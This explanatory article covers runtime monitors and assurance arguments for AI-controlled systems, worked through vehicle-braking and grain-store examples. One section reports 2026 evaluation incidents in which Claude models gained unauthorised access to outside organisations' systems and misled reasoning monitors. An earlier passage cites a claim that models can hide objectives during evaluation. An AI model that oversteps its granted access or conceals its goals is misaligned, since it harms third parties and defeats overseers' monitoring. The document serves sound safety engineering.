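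In one simulation, a controller adjusted the flow into a water tank every two seconds. The controller monitor blocked an unsafe command at 4 seconds. Between 12 and 14 seconds, the tank received slightly more water than the model allowed for. The controller monitor could not detect this because the command was acceptable, but the model monitor detected it at 14 seconds. The disturbance was small enough for the fallback to prevent an overflow.

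### A vehicle that has to stop

Suppose a neural network drives a delivery vehicle towards a stationary obstacle. In the model, the brakes always slow the vehicle by at least B = 5 metres per second squared, its greatest acceleration is A = 2 metres per second squared, and a check takes place every ε = 0.5 seconds. A monitor that detected only collisions would respond too late to prevent them. At 10 metres per second, a vehicle braking at B needs 10 metres to stop, so it can't avoid the obstacle if it starts braking 3 metres away. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, note more generally that ordinary software can sometimes stop and try again after a violation, but a physical system can't go back in time.

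The controller monitor instead checks whether the vehicle could still stop if it carried out the command for half a second and then braked. *Collaborative Verification-Driven Engineering of Hybrid Systems* (2014) gives the distance needed before full acceleration from speed v:

v²/2B + (A/B + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)

At 10 metres per second, this is 10 + 1.4 × 5.25 = 17.35 metres. Coasting (A = 0) needs 15 metres, so if the obstacle is 16 metres away, the network may coast but not accelerate. If it commands full acceleration, the monitor discards the command and applies the brakes.

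Now suppose the road is wet and the brakes slow the vehicle by only 3 metres per second squared. After half a second, the model allows a speed of at most 7.5 metres per second, but the vehicle is still travelling at 8.5. The model monitor correctly reports a failure and triggers the fallback, which is to brake, but the vehicle is already braking as hard as it can. It needs 16.7 metres to stop from where it began braking, and the obstacle is only 16 metres from that point, so the vehicle hits it at 2 metres per second.

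The theorems guarantee that a fallback can always recover from an unsafe command, because the monitor discards the command before it takes effect. If the system departs from the model, the guarantee holds only if the fallback steps in when the departure begins and its own effects match the model. An engineer who expects wet roads can use B = 3 from the start. The vehicle then needs 25.4 metres of room to accelerate and 21.7 to coast, so it is safe on this road but drives more cautiously everywhere.

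The monitor also depends on its sensors. If the distance reading may be off by up to 1 metre, the engineer can add 1 metre to each limit, and the 2018 paper extends the method to bounded errors of this kind. Larger errors can escape detection. If a sensor always overstates the distance by 5 metres, the changes between readings are still correct, so the readings match the model even as the vehicle drives into the obstacle. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) applies a similar braking rule to red lights that a car's perception software detects, with a milder speed restriction when confidence is low. Such a guard can't respond to a light that the software misses.

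*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) used ModelPlex with a network that controls a car on a simulated highway, and found an assumption that was false in the simulator. According to the written specification, the "brake" action always slowed the car. In the simulator, it lowered a target speed by 5, so a car travelling at 10 with a target of 20 got a new target of 15 and sped up.

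Prebet and colleagues trained a new network with direct control of the brakes. But in early experiments, the simulator departed from the model so often that a strict model monitor would have disabled their safety shield in most situations. They settled for checking only the most critical conditions. Mitsch and Platzer regard frequent monitor failures as a sign that engineers should revise the model.

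### Requirements that a monitor can't check

These monitors check whether the world behaves like the model used in the proof, but they can't detect that someone proved the wrong property. For example, every monitor would pass if the delivery vehicle stopped as the proof guarantees, but in the middle of a railway crossing.

Alignment requirements are also harder to monitor than requirements on distance or speed, because no existing sensor detects hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that observing a model's outputs can't solve this problem, because a model can hide an objective during evaluation.

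They see more promise in probes, simple classifiers that work on a network's internal activations. In a study they cite, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses in realistic scenarios and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. This signal is useful, but operators would find it hard to act on because, if one response in 10,000 is deceptive, such a probe raises more than 100 false alarms for every true one.

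A monitor also needs a safe fallback, such as braking in a car, but many AI systems have no action that is safe in every case. In the blood thinner example, giving no drug led to more strokes than either dose. A monitor also can't take back an email that has already been sent. When nobody is available to decide, Krentsel and colleagues would limit an AI agent to reversible actions, such as changes inside an isolated copy of a system, and require a person's approval for anything irreversible. This limit works only if the copy is isolated.

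### The isolation failures of 2026

Developers test models' hacking skills in closed environments, usually with the models' safeguards off. These tests are safe only if nothing the model does can reach a real system. That assumption failed in July 2026, when activity from an OpenAI evaluation reached Hugging Face's production systems.

In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four occurred in evaluations from the same outside partner. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic found three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, it found the fourth, from January, among transcripts that the first search had missed. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar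 severity.

A proof about the models' behaviour in an isolated environment would not have applied to these runs. The incidents also exposed a missing requirement. Krentsel and colleagues point out that the models had no instruction to stop when the environment did not match its description.

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning described the internet as simulated. Researchers then reran parts of the transcripts with clearer signs that the environment was real. This made little difference to what Claude Mythos 5 did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to recklessness and to reasoning biased towards continuing the task, but still believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents.

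The assessment also shows that a monitor can pick up a false assumption from the model it reviews. Anthropic tested new monitors that review a model's reasoning after a run. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. A direct test of the network connection doesn't depend on the model's account. Krentsel and colleagues recommend running such a test before every evaluation, in an environment that blocks all outgoing connections except approved ones.

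This check would not have helped in every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes the misconfigured tests from an incident AISI reported in August, in which testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access.

### Recording what is proved, measured and assumed

An assurance argument supports a claim about a system by linking it to evidence and assumptions. Krentsel and colleagues want each version of the argument to include the approved scope, the owner of each part and what would invalidate the argument.

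The record needs a separate entry for the step from requirement to formula. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) distinguishes the soundness of a verifier from formalisation fidelity, which is how well a formal statement captures the requirement. In Tan's framework, the record therefore names an approved formal statement with a declared scope and version. The recorded approval does not prove that the statement captures the requirement.

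Tan tried the framework on the structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing, divided into 17 units of work. An AI-generated design program passed all 23 automatic checks. Some of the calculated stresses were also favourable, but there was weaker evidence of the calculation's precision than the plan required, so the criteria for those stresses went to an engineer for judgement instead of passing.

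A short argument for the grain store might begin with the requirement that damp grain stay out of the silo. The storekeeper approves a formal version of this requirement, which is that grain with a true moisture of at least 0.75 goes to the dryer. If the meter reads at most 0.05 too low, its reading for such grain is at least 0.7. For readings from 0.7 to 1, h₁ is at least 0.4 and h₂ is at most 0.3, so the output y is at most −0.1, which sends the grain to the dryer.

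| Claim | Status | Owner | What would invalidate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grain below 0.75 keeps for six months | Assumed, from past harvests | Storekeeper | Mould in such grain, or a new crop |
| The meter reads at most 0.05 too low | Measured on 60 samples | Maintenance engineer | A larger error, or a new meter |
| y is at most −0.1 for readings from 0.7 to 1 | Proved | Verification engineer | New weights, or a bug in the verifier |
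| The program's output differs from y by less than 0.1 | Measured at all 301 possible readings | Software engineer | A new build, compiler or processor |
| The gate follows the program's output | Assumed, with a position sensor as monitor | Site manager | A mismatch between sensor and output |

The evidence for one of the two measured claims is much stronger than for the other. The meter reports moisture in steps of 0.001, so the software engineer can test every reading from 0.7 to 1, which is as good as a proof for that build on that machine. The meter's accuracy, however, can only be checked on a sample. By a rule of thumb that Tan quotes, if 60 samples show no error larger than claimed, such errors could still occur in up to about 5% of readings. More meter samples would therefore strengthen this argument, while a better verifier would add almost nothing.

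### Revising the argument after a failure

Suppose the storekeeper finds mould in the spring. In the procedure Krentsel and colleagues propose, the team first preserves the evidence: the readings, the program's outputs, the software version and some of the grain. It then works out which part of the argument was wrong, revises that part and runs the verification again. The team deploys the new version gradually, perhaps starting in one silo, with stated conditions for stopping.

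The repair depends on the diagnosis, because the same mould can have different causes:

| What the records show | Diagnosis | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The meter read 0.74, but the program's output was positive | The program lacks the proved property | Fix the program and add a test |
| The meter read 0.66 for grain at 0.78 | Model gap: the meter's error was 0.12 | Replace the meter, or allow for the larger error and verify again |
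| The meter read 0.66 for grain at 0.70 | Requirement gap: grain at 0.70 doesn't keep | Lower the moisture limit and verify again |

The network may not pass a second verification. The property has to hold from a reading of 0.63 if the team keeps the meter and allows for an error of 0.12, or from 0.65 if it lowers the moisture limit to 0.70. The network's output y is 0.11 at the first reading and 0.05 at the second. Both outputs are positive, so the network would store the grain and fail verification in either case. The developer then has to retrain it, even though the old proof contained no mistake. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proposes changing the physical equations, the control software and the safety proof together, so that a corrected model comes with a controller that is safe under that model.

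Krentsel and colleagues also propose keeping each repair as a "lesson" with an owner, a scope and conditions for review, because repairs can go out of date. For example, doubling a program's time limits to cope with a slow service makes sense only until someone fixes the service.

They also want operators to take independent measurements, since monitors, like code reviewers, can miss whatever the written requirements leave out. In the grain store, a thermometer in the silo would work. Mouldy grain gives off heat, so a rise in temperature could reveal the problem whether the fault lay in the meter, the program or the moisture limit.
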